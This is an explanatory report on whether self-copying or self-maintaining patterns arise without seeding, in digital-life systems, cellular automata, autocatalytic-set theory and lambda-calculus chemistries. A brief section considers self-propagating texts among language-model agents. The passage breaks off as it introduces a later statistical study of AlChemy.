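# Can self-sustaining patterns arise unseeded in populations of interacting programs and AI agents?

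## What counts as a self-sustaining pattern that nobody planted

A self-sustaining pattern is a structure that keeps itself in existence by copying itself or by continually rebuilding its own parts. Living things are the familiar example, but mathematicians and computer scientists have designed artificial ones since the 1940s. The field that grew out of this work, artificial life, studies such patterns in grids of cells, simulated chemistries and populations of small programs. Populations of AI agents, which exchange messages and can rewrite parts of themselves, are a recent addition to these settings. In any of them, one can ask whether self-sustaining patterns appear on their own or only where somebody has put one in.

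Much of the best-known work starts with a planted pattern. The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds a population of self-copying programs. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how each run started with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor". This program finds its own beginning and end in memory, calculates its length, reserves a free block of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy as a new program. After about 400,000 executed instructions, some 375 of these programs fill the memory.

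Tierra inspired a second system, Avida, which began at Caltech in 1993, according to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*. Each Avida program has its own virtual processor and copies its list of instructions into new memory, with occasional errors (Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna, 2023, *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform*). Like Tierra, Avida usually starts from an ancestor. One standard version, with a letter for each instruction, is wzcagczvfcaxgab. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) estimates that a thousand processors would need about 50,000 years to find one particular string of that length. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) tested a billion random strings of fifteen instructions and found 58 that replicate, although Avida's designers had written an ancestor because they assumed that chance would never produce one (*Does self-replication imply evolvability?*).

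In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, without planting an ancestor. They repeatedly joined random pairs end to end and ran them, so that the programs could overwrite one another. Self-copying programs appeared in many of the runs.

### Seeds, substrates, replicators and sets

A seed is a working self-copying or self-maintaining structure that the experimenter places in the population at the start, such as Ray's ancestor. The substrate is the fixed rules and machinery on which a population runs. In Tierra, it is the simulated computer, with its 32 instructions and its rules for allotting memory and clearing out old programs. A soup is a population of programs that meet at random and can rewrite one another, like the one in *Computational Life*.

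A self-replicator is a structure whose own activity produces further working copies of it. The ancestor is an example. Because the copies must work, the definition excludes programs that divide only once, into two programs that cannot divide again. LaBar and colleagues found many of these and left them out of their count.

A self-maintaining set is a group of components that keep producing one another, so the group lasts even as its members are replaced. No member has to copy itself. *Bit by Bit*, an essay on the Darwinian basis of life, describes a very small set of two RNA enzymes, each of which makes the other by joining two shorter pieces of RNA.

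### How a designed replicator works

John von Neumann asked in the 1940s how a machine could build something as complicated as itself. He used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together, each according to its own state and the states of its neighbours. Each cell in his grid could be in any of 29 states. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) explains that the machine uses a description of itself twice, first interpreting it as building instructions and then copying it uninterpreted into the offspring. Because the machine copies the description, the description doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on without end.

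Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, gives the logic in a compact notation. Write d_X for the description of a machine X. A constructor A builds any machine from its description:

(A, d_X) → X

A copier B duplicates any description:

(B, d_X) → d_X

Now combine them into a machine D that runs A, then runs B, then loads the copied description into the newly built machine:

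(D, d_X) → (X, d_X)

D is itself a machine with a description, so it can take the place of X:

(D, d_D) → (D, d_D)

The original D remains beside a second D, which holds its own instructions and can repeat the process. Neither A nor B could do this alone. Given its own description, A builds another A, but the new A has no description to work from. B copies any description it receives but never builds another B.

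*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives an estimate of 50,000 to 200,000 cells for von Neumann's full design. In 1984 Christopher Langton reduced this to 86 cells, with eight possible states each, by dropping the requirement that the machine be able to build any pattern. In Langton's loop, instructions circulate around a ring. The loop follows them to build a daughter ring and also copies them into it. Because the daughters are exact copies, *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) calls the loop self-replicating and reserves "self-reproducing" for systems whose copies can vary and pass the variation on. Sayama's "evoloops" of 1999 added this heritable variation.

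In each of these cases, somebody designed a replicator and it worked, which shows that replicators are possible but not how often they would arise undesigned. Even where designed replicators work, undesigned ones may be rare or absent. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a minimal language called SUBLEQ, in which hand-made replicators run well, and saw none arise.

### Two senses of "unseeded"

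A population is unseeded in the strict sense if it starts from random material and contains no designed replicator. The random soup meets this definition, as does the system in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026). In that system, the surrounding software supplies random programs, mutates them and biases which ones interact, but the programs do any copying themselves.

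A strictly unseeded system can still be designed. Someone chose to give the language in *Computational Life* an instruction that copies a byte from one place to another. Cotler and colleagues object that in all program-based systems, the interpreter or virtual machine does most of the constructing, and the replicator only has to copy a description. Von Neumann's machine had to carry its constructor with it. Results from soups therefore always depend on the substrate, and a substrate that supplies more of the machinery makes the test easier to pass.

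A population can be seeded with programs that nobody designed. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) checked every possible Avida program of eight instructions, found 914 replicators, and then started populations with ten copies of each. Although nobody had written these programs, the populations were seeded because the experimenters put working replicators in them.

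The weak sense applies to populations of trained models. Nobody planted the pattern, but the agents may already carry it, or a tendency toward it, from their training. Such agents can never meet the strict condition because of what they consist of.

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The model alone keeps nothing from one call to the next. A language-model agent is a model run in a loop by an ordinary program. The program gives the model a goal and a record of recent events, carries out the action specified in the output, such as running code or messaging another agent, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. An agent can change itself by saving notes that the program will insert into later inputs or, if it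 has permission, by editing the files that contain its standing instructions, its tools or the code of the loop. It can also change through further training, which alters the weights and may use the agent's own past output. Notes and files leave the weights untouched, so deleting the text undoes the change, but they can still change behaviour greatly because the model responds to everything in its input.

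The strict condition is hard to meet with trained models because their training text includes chain letters, virus source code, scripture and fiction about machines that multiply. An experimenter can keep self-copying messages out of the prompts, but removing everything the model learned about them is much harder. A network with random weights would satisfy the strict condition, but it produces gibberish and cannot act as an agent. If a group of agents starts passing around a text that gets each reader to pass it on, the text plays the part of von Neumann's description, and the model that reads and rewrites it is part of the substrate. That substrate provides far more than a byte-copying instruction does. Such a result is therefore evidence about what populations of trained systems do, but much weaker evidence about whether self-copying can come from nothing.

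### First appearance and takeover

First appearance is the moment when one working self-replicator exists, whether or not it survives. Takeover comes later, when its copies fill most of the population. Tierra starts with a self-replicator, so it can provide evidence only about takeover and what follows.

In a soup, the formation of the first replicator and a takeover have to be detected in different ways. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attached a hidden tag to every byte, recording where and when it entered the soup, and programs copied the tags along with the bytes. A run begins with about eight million distinct tags, and without a takeover the number drifts down to around three million and stays there. A sudden drop, as a few tags come to dominate, marks a takeover. The researchers then traced the dominant tags back to the program and round in which the first replicator had formed.

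A replicator can also appear without taking over. *Computational Life* describes an earlier system, Coreworld, in which experimenters inserted a working replicator of some complexity. It failed to take over, and its own copying errors eventually drove it extinct. If the same program had arisen by chance, a count of takeovers would have missed it, so such counts give a lower bound on how often replicators appear.

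### Four tests

A pattern that nobody planted may still not sustain itself. Edward Moore proposed in 1962 to settle the matter by counting: a pattern in a cellular automaton replicates itself if, given enough time, the grid contains as many copies as one likes. This lets in too much. Under one simple rule, in which each cell becomes the sum of its neighbours with 1 + 1 counted as 0, Doubrovinski proves that every finite pattern multiplies without limit, random noise included. Sayama and Nehaniv put the copying in such cases down to the "physics" of the grid, since nothing about the pattern contributes to it. Four questions do better than a bare count:

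- Turnover: does the pattern persist when its members are replaced?
- Causation: does its own structure cause its persistence?
- Spread: does it spread to new places, or re-form after something breaks it up?
- Inheritance: do its variations pass to whatever it produces?

Causation is the hardest to establish. Doubrovinski tests for it by intervening. If an experimenter changes the part of an object that serves as its code, the offspring should inherit the change. Damage to the part that serves as its machine should not appear in the offspring, because the code rebuilds the machine. Removing the machine should stop the code from being copied. In an abstract model of reproduction, Doubrovinski shows that nothing computed from the observed run alone can determine whether a machine was built from its description or copied by something else. This is a problem for studying any population that observers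 can record but cannot rerun.

Causation also comes in degrees. In an example from Zachar and Szathmáry's *A New Replicator* (2010), nests multiply as birds do, and a nesting bird cannot breed without a nest. But only the bird can start the cycle by itself, so they class the nest as a dependent replicator. All programs that need an interpreter and texts that need a reader are also dependent to some extent.

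Zachar and Szathmáry quote a test for inheritance from John Maynard Smith and Szathmáry. If an A gives rise to two As, the test is whether a variant B put in its place gives rise to two Bs. A self-maintaining set may meet the turnover criterion even if it is unclear whether the set passes this test. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) points out that a closed loop of mutual production does not by itself determine which components, if any, carry inherited information.

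A candle flame passes the test of turnover, since its fuel and gases are constantly replaced. It does fairly well on causation, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and it spreads to anything flammable nearby. It fails on inheritance, because a new flame's colour and heat depend on its fuel and air, not on the flame that lit it. Dill and Agozzino (2021), in *Driving forces in the origins of life*, exclude fires from living things for this reason.

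Whether a crystal counts as a self-sustaining pattern depends on the kind of crystal. A salt crystal lasts mainly because its atoms stay put, rather than through turnover. Its surface acts as a template for the next layer, and broken fragments can start new crystals, but pure salt has only one lattice, so its structure can't vary. By contrast, *Self-replication and evolution of DNA crystals* (2005) describes crystals of DNA tiles that carry a designed sequence and multiply by breaking, with each fragment carrying the same information as the whole.

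A quine is a program that prints its own code. It doesn't spread by itself, since the printout does nothing until somebody runs it. Cotler and colleagues deny that it is a full self-replicator because it reproduces a description of the copying mechanism without the mechanism. But quines handle inheritance surprisingly well. A typical quine holds its text twice, once as quoted data and once as running code. A remark added in the right place in the quoted data will appear in both parts of the output and of every later generation, but the next printout drops a remark added only to the running code. The quine makes the same double use of a description as von Neumann's self-replicator, in a line or two of code.

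A computer virus survives the deletion of individual infected files as long as others remain, it spreads, and its own code directs the copying, though the operating system carries out much of it. It is less clear whether a virus meets the test of inheritance. A change that left the virus working would pass to its copies, but nearly every random change to ordinary machine code is fatal, and Ray held that viruses replicate without being able to evolve. For that reason he gave Tierra a language in which programs were more likely to survive random changes. He confined it to a simulated computer partly because self-copying programs that evolved on real machines might be hard to eradicate. By these tests a virus is a better example of a self-sustaining pattern than a flame, a crystal or a quine, but it is planted, since somebody wrote and released it.

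## What mathematical theory predicts

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued in the 1980s that self-maintaining sets of reactions called autocatalytic sets need no designer, because any sufficiently varied mixture of molecules should contain one. A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a reaction without being used up. A set of reactions is autocatalytic if each reaction has a catalyst among the set's own molecules, and if the reactions together can build every molecule they need from food, the simple molecules that the environment supplies.

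As the variety of molecules grows, the number of possible reactions grows faster. A simple model represents molecules as strings of 0s and 1s up to a maximum length n and allows two kinds of reaction: joining two strings end to end and cutting one string in two. With n = 5 there are 62 strings and 196 possible joins, or about 3 joins per string. With n = 20 there are about 2.1 million strings and 37.7 million joins, or about 18 per string. If any given molecule catalyses any given reaction with a fixed probability p, every new kind of molecule is another candidate catalyst for every reaction, so the share of reactions with a catalyst also rises with variety. *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth* describes the sequence: isolated reactions acquire catalysts, then neighbouring pairs, then clusters, until a few more catalysed reactions link the clusters into one giant network that contains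 an autocatalytic set. This is a phase transition, an abrupt change that follows a slight change in one quantity, as when water boils. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (Solé and De Domenico, 2025) reviews several early steps toward life in these terms.

The weak point is the assumption that p stays fixed as n grows. If p is one in a million, an average molecule catalyses about 38 joins when n is 20 and about 60,000 when n is 30. Critics pointed out that no realistic molecule could catalyse that many joins.

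### Finding the largest set by deletion

Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel turned the idea into a formal definition with a quick test. It takes four ingredients: a set of molecules X, a set of reactions R, a list C of which molecules catalyse which reactions, and a food set F. For any group of reactions R′, the closure of F is the food plus everything that those reactions can make from it, ignoring catalysts for the moment. A non-empty R′ is a RAF set ("reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated") if it meets two conditions:

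- every reaction in R′ has at least one catalyst in the closure;
- every ingredient of every reaction in R′ is in the closure.

*Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, Kauffman and Steel, 2011) gives the algorithm in its simplest form. It starts with all the reactions and computes the closure. It then deletes each reaction that lacks an ingredient or a catalyst in the closure, and repeats both steps until there is nothing left to delete. Deleting reactions can only shrink the closure, so a reaction that fails this test would also fail it in any smaller set of the remaining reactions. The algorithm therefore never deletes a member of a RAF set, and what remains is the largest RAF set, or nothing if the network contains none.

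The procedure is short enough to run by hand. Reactions 1 to 4 below come from an example in *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman, 2012). This report adds reactions 5 and 6 so that the algorithm has something to delete. The food is 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11.

| | Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 0 → 100 | 01100 |
| 2 | 01 + 100 → 01100 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 1 → 101 | 0 |
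| 4 | 11 + 10 → 1110 | 101 |
| 5 | 101 + 1 → 1011 | 0010 |
| 6 | 1011 + 0 → 10110 | 101 |

On the first pass, the closure contains the food and all six products. The algorithm removes reaction 5 because nothing makes its catalyst, 0010. It keeps reaction 6 because the closure still contains 1011, one of that reaction's ingredients. On the second pass, the closure no longer contains 1011, so the algorithm removes reaction 6 too. On the third pass, every remaining reaction has its ingredients and a catalyst, so the algorithm stops with reactions 1 to 4.

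The example also shows how weak the definition's requirements are. Reaction 3 is a RAF set by itself because its ingredients and catalyst are all food, yet its product does not help to make more of itself. Reactions 1 and 2 form a loop, because 01100 catalyses the reaction that makes 100, and 100 is an ingredient of 01100. But neither reaction has both its catalyst and all its ingredients until the other has run, so some 100 must first form by the slow, uncatalysed version of reaction 1. *Autocatalytic Sets Extended* (2012) reports that some of the sets the algorithm found in random networks have the same problem. A RAF set is therefore a set of reactions that could support one another, but it may still need a chance event to get started.

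Mossel and Steel (2004), in *Random Biochemical Networks*, examined a stricter definition in which each catalyst must already exist when its reaction first runs. Reactions 3 and 4 meet this requirement, but reactions 1 and 2 do not. Sets that fit the stricter definition need far more catalysis, and each molecule must catalyse some fixed fraction of all the reactions in the system.

Finding a RAF set is fast even in large networks, but close variants of the problem are hard. Mossel and Steel prove that deciding whether a RAF set exists is NP-complete if molecules can also block reactions, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as networks grow. Bendeks and Kuperberg (2026) prove in *Detecting autocatalytic cores* that it is also NP-complete to detect a minimal subnetwork that can make more of each of its own internal molecules. Reaction 3 alone could not do this.

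### How much catalysis it takes

Mossel and Steel also answered the complaint about versatile molecules. Suppose each molecule catalyses λn joins on average, for some number λ. There are roughly n joins per molecule, so each join has about λ catalysts on average, and the chance that it has none is about e^(−λ). A string of length L can form in L − 1 different ways, one for each place where two pieces could meet. The chance that all of these lack a catalyst is e^(−λ(L−1)). There are 2^L strings of length L, so with food of up to two symbols the expected number of strings that no catalysed join can make is at most

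2³e^(−2λ) + 2⁴e^(−3λ) + 2⁵e^(−4λ) + …

With λ = 4 this comes to about 0.003, so the chance that catalysed joins can build every molecule in the system is above 99%. If they can, the whole system is a RAF set. Every RAF set must include at least one reaction whose ingredients are all food. There are only 36 such joins here, and if λ is close to zero, probably none of them has a catalyst, so there is probably no RAF set. The required catalysis per molecule therefore grows in proportion to n, whereas in Kauffman's original argument it grew exponentially.

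In simulations the requirement is much lower still. Hordijk and colleagues generated random networks with n from 7 to 20 and measured how much catalysis was needed for half of them to contain a RAF set. At n = 20, each molecule had to catalyse 1.475 reactions on average, compared with 32.7 by the formula, and the figure rose by only about 0.02 for each extra unit of length. Part of the gap arises because the proof concerns RAF sets that include every molecule, while the simulations counted any RAF set. But when Hordijk and colleagues also required every molecule to be included in the simulations, the catalysis needed still rose less than half as fast as the formula predicts.

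They also held p fixed and increased n, which is closer to Kauffman's picture. With p at one in 100,000, no network up to n = 12 contained a RAF set, 98% did at n = 13, and all did from n = 14. With p at one in a million, the jump came at n = 16, where there are about 131,000 kinds of molecule. So a tenfold drop in p raises the length at which the jump comes by about three units. In both cases, the jump comes as the average number of joins a molecule catalyses rises from slightly less than one to slightly less than two.

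The sets that appear are smaller than Kauffman expected. In the 2012 study, Hordijk and colleagues found that the largest RAF set near the threshold held about 15% of all reactions in small systems and about 6% at n = 16, too few to be a giant component. Catalysis also need not be spread evenly across molecules. Kim and Sönmez (2026), in *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?*, gave each molecule a random catalytic strength. If the distribution of strengths has a tail heavy enough to make its mean infinite, a RAF set becomes almost certain in large systems even as the baseline level of catalysis falls to zero, and a single extremely active molecule can be enough to produce one. They also show that Mossel and Steel's criteria can fail when the chance of catalysis depends on the reaction as well as the molecule, because catalysis can be high on average but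 missing from the few reactions that start from food.

How far this applies to real chemistry is less certain. *Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions* (2016) reports that the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli* contains a RAF set of close to 1,800 reactions, but that network is a product of evolution, so it can't show that such sets form unaided. In *Evolution before genes*, Vasas, Fernando and colleagues (2012) split p into the chance that a molecule is a catalyst at all and the chance that a catalyst works on a given reaction. Networks still formed in their simulations when both were high enough, but they knew of no random polymer chemistry in which both are. When they also gave each molecule a 1 in 100 chance of eliminating any given other, the networks stopped growing. At 1 in 1,000, the networks grew unevenly but still became large. Nothing in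 the definition of a RAF set is specific to chemistry, so programs that help to write other programs could form one too. The theory doesn't give a value of p for programs, though, so it has to be measured by experiment.

### Persisting without evolving

Self-maintaining sets appear in simulated chemistries, but a set that lasts may still be unable to improve. Manfred Eigen, a chemist who developed much of the theory of molecular evolution, dismissed autocatalytic sets of proteins for this reason in 1971. If a new protein arises by accident in such a set and then disappears, nothing in the set can make it again.

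*Lack of evolvability in self-sustaining autocatalytic networks* (Vasas, Szathmáry and Santos, 2010) tested the objection on GARD, a model in which droplets of fatty molecules grow by taking in more molecules from their surroundings. The molecules already in a droplet affect how fast each kind joins. When the droplet is large enough, it splits at random and each half gets part of the mixture, so offspring inherit a composition rather than a sequence.

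Vasas and colleagues studied droplets that started with three molecules, drawn from ten kinds, and split at six, which allowed 220 possible starting compositions. They calculated how common each would become, then gave one of them a growth advantage. A composition ranked 196th became 20.6% more common with the advantage but stayed near the bottom. One ranked fifth gained 3.6%, and the order of the top 24 didn't change. In a larger simulation with 100 kinds of molecule and 1,500 droplets, the population followed almost the same course with selection as without it. Selection had little effect because copying was poor. Many compositions arose more often when droplets of other compositions split than through accurate copying, so the benefit of a growth advantage passed to other types.

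These results concern droplets, and Kauffman's polymers might behave differently. The three critics joined Kauffman and Chrisantha Fernando to find out. In *Evolution before genes*, they enclosed polymer networks in compartments that grow and divide. The original kind of network always settled into the same stable state, or attractor, whatever mixture it started from, so there was no variation for selection to act on. Adding molecules that block others produced several attractors, but that was not enough for selection to work, because the compartments stayed in one attractor or wandered between them regardless of which one selection favoured.

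A network with more than one autocatalytic core did work. A core is a group of molecules linked in loops so that any one of them is enough to regenerate the rest, as 100 or 01100 would be in the hand-run example. The core also produces a periphery of molecules that it doesn't depend on. Vasas and colleagues allowed rare uncatalysed reactions to introduce new molecules, and in 5 of 460 runs this started a new loop that lasted. A compartment could then have the extra core or lack it, and a daughter compartment inherited the core if it received at least one of the core's molecules. Compartments with the extra core grew faster and made up most of the population, but giving those without it a selective advantage of just 1% was enough to make them the majority.

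Such networks narrowly pass the test of inheritance. Each core carries one bit of heritable information, so ten independent cores would allow at most 1,024 combinations, while a string of 100 binary symbols has about 10³⁰ possible forms. Vasas and colleagues doubt that the networks could support open-ended evolution, but the networks may have helped molecules that copy sequences to emerge.

GARD's designers still maintain that it shows selection. Their evidence, in *Systems protobiology* (Lancet, Zidovetzki and Markovitch, 2018), is that different compositions come to dominate when the surrounding chemicals change. The 2010 paper had already argued that any chemical network shifts when its supplies change, with or without heredity. Such a shift is therefore weak evidence of selection unless rival compositions also compete under the same conditions. A review, *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian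 Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems*, attributes such disagreements partly to neglected factors such as system size and partly to how few parameter settings anyone has explored. On present evidence, a network with a single core persists but hardly evolves, while one with several cores can evolve a little.

### From one replicator to a full population

A self-replicator that copies a sequence avoids this limit, but its first danger is bad luck. Imagine that one has just formed in a soup. At each step, every copy either makes another copy, with probability b, or something overwrites it first, with probability 1 − b. Mathematicians call this a branching process. Let q be the probability that the whole line descended from one copy eventually dies out. Either the first copy perishes at once, or it becomes two copies and both of their lines die out later:

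q = (1 − b) + bq²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = (1 − b)/b, and the smaller of them is the true probability. If b is one half or less, extinction is certain. Above one half, survival is possible but far from assured:

| Chance of copying before loss (b) | Average growth per step | Survival from 1 copy | Survival from 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 0.51 | 2% | 3.9% | 33% |
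| 0.60 | 20% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 67% | over 99.9% |

A replicator that grows by 20% per step on average still dies out two times in three, usually within the first three steps. It would have to appear three times, on average, for each takeover, and one that grows by 2% would have to appear about 25 times. A count of takeovers would therefore miss most of the replicators that formed. The last column shows why planting ten copies, as C G and colleagues did with their Avida programs, gives a replicator a much better start than chance would. Anything that spreads among AI agents must also meet the requirement that each copy leave more than one successor on average.

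Once there are a few dozen copies, luck matters little and growth is close to exponential. It slows as copies run out of other programs to overwrite and begin to overwrite one another. The standard description is the logistic equation, in which N is the number of copies, r the growth rate and K the size of the population:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

In a soup of 131,072 programs, the size used in *Computational Life*, a replicator that grows by 20% per step would reach 1% of the population after about 39 steps, half after 65 and 99% after 90. A line that survives has usually had a lucky start, so it would reach these levels a few steps earlier. An observer who looked only at the soup's overall make-up would see almost nothing for more than a third of this time, and the takeover would then look sudden even though the growth rate had never increased.

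### The error threshold

Copying errors set a further limit. Eigen asked how long a sequence can be before errors destroy it faster than selection can preserve it. Take a "master" sequence of L symbols that copies itself s times as fast as its mutants do. Each symbol has a probability u of being wrong in the copy, so the chance of a perfect copy is Q = (1 − u)^L, or about e^(−uL). If the master makes up a fraction x of the population, it contributes sx of the new copies, of which sxQ are correct, and the mutants contribute 1 − x. Ignore the tiny chance that a mutant turns back into the master. The master's share holds steady when

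x = sxQ / (sx + 1 − x), which gives x = (sQ − 1)/(s − 1).

This is above zero only if sQ is greater than 1. Substituting e^(−uL) for Q and taking logarithms gives the error threshold:

L < ln(s)/u

Suppose the master copies twice as fast as its mutants and one symbol in a hundred is miscopied. Then the limit is ln(2)/0.01, or about 69 symbols. A master of 50 symbols makes perfect copies 60.5% of the time and settles at 21% of the population, with its mutants making up the rest. At 80 symbols it makes perfect copies only 45% of the time, sQ falls to 0.89, and the master disappears even though it's still the fastest copier. Halving the error rate doubles the limit, but raising s to 10 lifts it only to about 230 symbols, because the limit depends on the logarithm of s. By the same formula, Ray's 80-instruction ancestor, with a twofold advantage, would need an error rate below about one instruction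 in 115. Solé and De Domenico count the error threshold as a phase transition because the information is lost abruptly as the error rate rises.

The formula makes the strong simplifying assumptions that all mutants are equally good, every symbol is essential, and mutants can copy themselves. If some positions can hold any symbol, L counts only the others. In many programming languages, most errors would stop a program from copying at all. These broken copies don't compete with working programs, but the working programs must still multiply faster than they are lost. In the branching model above, a copying step leaves the original plus a new copy that works with probability Q, so growth requires b(1 + Q) > 1. With b = 0.6 and one error per hundred symbols, the replicator can have at most 40 symbols. The Coreworld replicator that died of its own copying errors may have exceeded a limit like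 this one.

A short replicator is also much more likely to arise by chance than a long one. For both reasons, the first replicators in a random soup should be short, and longer ones should need either more accurate copying or a larger advantage.

### Universal computation is not enough

All of these calculations assume a substrate in which a replicator can exist. A system is computationally universal if it can imitate every Turing machine, an idealised computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Such a system can run any program, including a quine, but Cotler and colleagues prove that it may still be unable to host something that copies itself.

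They first had to define non-trivial copying. Under their minimal definition, a bounded pattern must pass through at least two different states, so that it does something, and its copies must multiply without limit. The surroundings must also be simple enough not to contain the copies already.

They then built a one-dimensional cellular automaton whose cells form a tape, with any number of heads moving along it. Each head leaves an arrow in every cell it departs from, pointing the way it went. When a head turns back along its own trail, the arrows in front of it point toward it. A head halts if it is about to enter a cell whose arrow points away from it, and heads also halt when they become adjacent. A single head on a tape without arrows never meets an arrow pointing away from it, so it can carry out any computation, which makes the automaton universal. But no head can reach the cell where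 a neighbouring head started, because either the neighbour or its trail will stop it. Heads therefore can't exchange information, and none can build or recruit another working head. A head can write out its own description many times, but the automaton has no replicators because the number of active copies stays bounded.

The construction removes contact between the active parts, which suggests that replication, unlike computation by a single head, requires such contact. Cotler and colleagues compare the automaton to an organism that can read its genes and make proteins but can't reproduce.

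They also identify a stronger property, global universality, that is sufficient. An automaton is globally universal if it can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension, block by block, so that neighbours in the simulated grid remain neighbours in the real one. It can therefore simulate an automaton that contains von Neumann's replicator. For the one-dimensional case they needed a one-dimensional replicator, which they obtained by fitting von Neumann's machine into a strip 2,000 cells high and treating each column as one cell with 29²⁰⁰⁰ possible states. They assume that a faithfully simulated replicator counts as a replicator. This is reasonable, but nobody yet has a complete definition of non-trivial self-replication to check it against.

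An automaton can support replicators without global universality. Reversible automata, which can run backwards as well as forwards, never have it, yet some of them support von Neumann's replicator. Langton's loops copy themselves even though they aren't capable of universal computation. Whether replicators are possible is unknown for some simple rules, such as Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton with two states per cell. Rule 110 is computationally universal, and Cotler and colleagues conjecture that it supports replicators.

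Even a sufficient condition of this kind guarantees only that a replicator can exist. If the cells of a reversible automaton start in independent random states, with every state equally likely, the grid remains just as random at every later step. Replicators would therefore be exactly as rare after a million steps as at the start and could never take over, even though a replicator placed in an empty grid would multiply freely. Unseeded replication also requires a substrate that can produce order from a random start.

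## Simulated chemistries in which functions produce one another

In the early 1990s Walter Fontana and Leo Buss built AlChemy, short for "algorithmic chemistry", to study how self-maintaining organisations arise. Its molecules are mathematical functions, and a reaction applies one function to another. In *The Arrival of the Fittest* (1994), they filled a simulated reactor with 1,000 random functions and watched which ones lasted.

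### Functions as molecules

AlChemy writes its functions in lambda calculus, a notation for computation that the logician Alonzo Church developed in the 1930s. In this notation λx.E is a function that takes an input x and returns E, and (A)B means A applied to B. To apply λx.E to B, delete the "λx." and put B wherever x stands in E. Two small examples:

(λx.x)B → B

(λx.λy.x)B → λy.B

The function in the first line is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The function in the second line wraps its input, B, in a new function that ignores whatever it receives and returns B. Inputs and outputs are all functions, so any expression can act on itself or any other.

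An expression with no substitutions left to make is in normal form. Some expressions never reach normal form. For example, applying λx.(x)x to itself gives the same expression again, without end. No general method can determine in advance which calculations will finish.

At each step AlChemy picks two expressions at random, applies the first to the second, reduces the result to normal form and adds it to the population:

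A + B → A + B + (A)B

Both A and B survive the collision. AlChemy then deletes one expression at random to hold the population at 1,000, so a kind of expression lasts only if collisions keep producing it. If the calculation needs more than 10,000 steps or 4,000 characters, the collision has no effect. Such a population is also called a Turing gas, and later soups of random programs work similarly.

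### Copiers and self-maintaining sets

Fontana and Buss sorted the outcomes into three levels. At Level 0 (L0), the surviving functions copy themselves or one another. Many runs ended with a single kind of function, the simplest of which is the identity function. It returns itself when applied to itself, so a soup that contains only identity functions can never change.

How the identity function gets that far is less obvious, because it copies other functions as readily as itself. Applied to B, it makes another B. It becomes more common when other functions keep producing it. For example, λx.λy.y turns any input into λy.y, which is the identity function with a different variable name. Applying λx.(x)x to the identity function also produces the identity function.

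These runs are strictly unseeded, but they are weak evidence that copying arises easily, because the identity function is among the shortest expressions in lambda calculus and the software that performs the substitutions does all the copying. Fontana and Buss warned against expecting self-replication to be as easy in real chemistry.

They then banned copying by having AlChemy discard any collision product that matched either of the colliding expressions. The soup now settled into what they call L1 organisations, self-maintaining sets in which no member copies itself.

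The simplest organisation they found consists of functions that pick out one of their inputs. One branch of it is small enough to work through by hand:

P₁ = λx.λy.x

P₂ = λx.λy.λz.y

P₃ = λw.λx.λy.λz.y

Each later member of the series has one more λ at the front. P₁ is the wrapping function from the earlier example, so it adds a λ to the front of whatever it acts on, turning P₁ into P₂ and P₂ into P₃. Every other member never uses its first input, so applying it to any function just removes its own first λ and gives the previous member of the series. The table shows the product when the function on the left acts on the function at the top, with brackets around products ruled out by the copying ban.

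| | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ |
| P₂ | (P₁) | P₁ | P₁ |
| P₃ | P₂ | (P₂) | P₂ |

Collisions between members produce only members of the series, so the set is closed, though it has infinitely many possible members. P₁ and P₂ are enough to maintain it, since P₁ acting on P₁ makes P₂, and P₂ acting on P₂ makes P₁. If all but one kind disappear, the remaining kind can rebuild the others. Most collisions produce members lower in the series, so the population concentrates around P₁ and P₂, while longer members appear and disappear.

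Such a set passes the tests of turnover and causation and can re-form after damage, but it doesn't reproduce. The reactor never contains two separate copies of an organisation that could compete, so Fontana and Buss concluded that natural selection could not have produced it. *From episodes to populations*, a paper on evolutionary explanation, argues that self-maintenance isn't needed and that differences in persistence are enough to make a population of functions evolve.

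To find other organisations, Fontana and Buss added filters that rejected expressions typical of the ones they had already seen. One of the new organisations contained two families of functions that behaved roughly like whole numbers under subtraction. One family could not make its own members longer and depended on the other to do so. The review *Theoretical perspective on synthetic man‑made life* finds that the lambda-calculus approach leads to conclusions about self-replication similar to those of the theory of RAF sets, but is more general and harder to use.

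At Level 2, two Level 1 organisations persist together, joined by "glue", the functions that arise when members of one organisation act on members of the other. Fontana and Buss merged two organisations from separate runs, with 54 and 41 kinds of function, and both lasted with the help of a separate collision rule for the glue. In another experiment, two organisations formed in the same soup under the ordinary rule. One vanished completely several times, and each time the other organisation and the glue re-created it, but it disappeared for good after about 380,000 collisions.

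### Running the experiment a thousand times

Fontana and Buss described a handful of organisations in detail but did not establish how often such organisations arise. Thirty years later, Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Self Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, recompiled the original program and gathered statistics.

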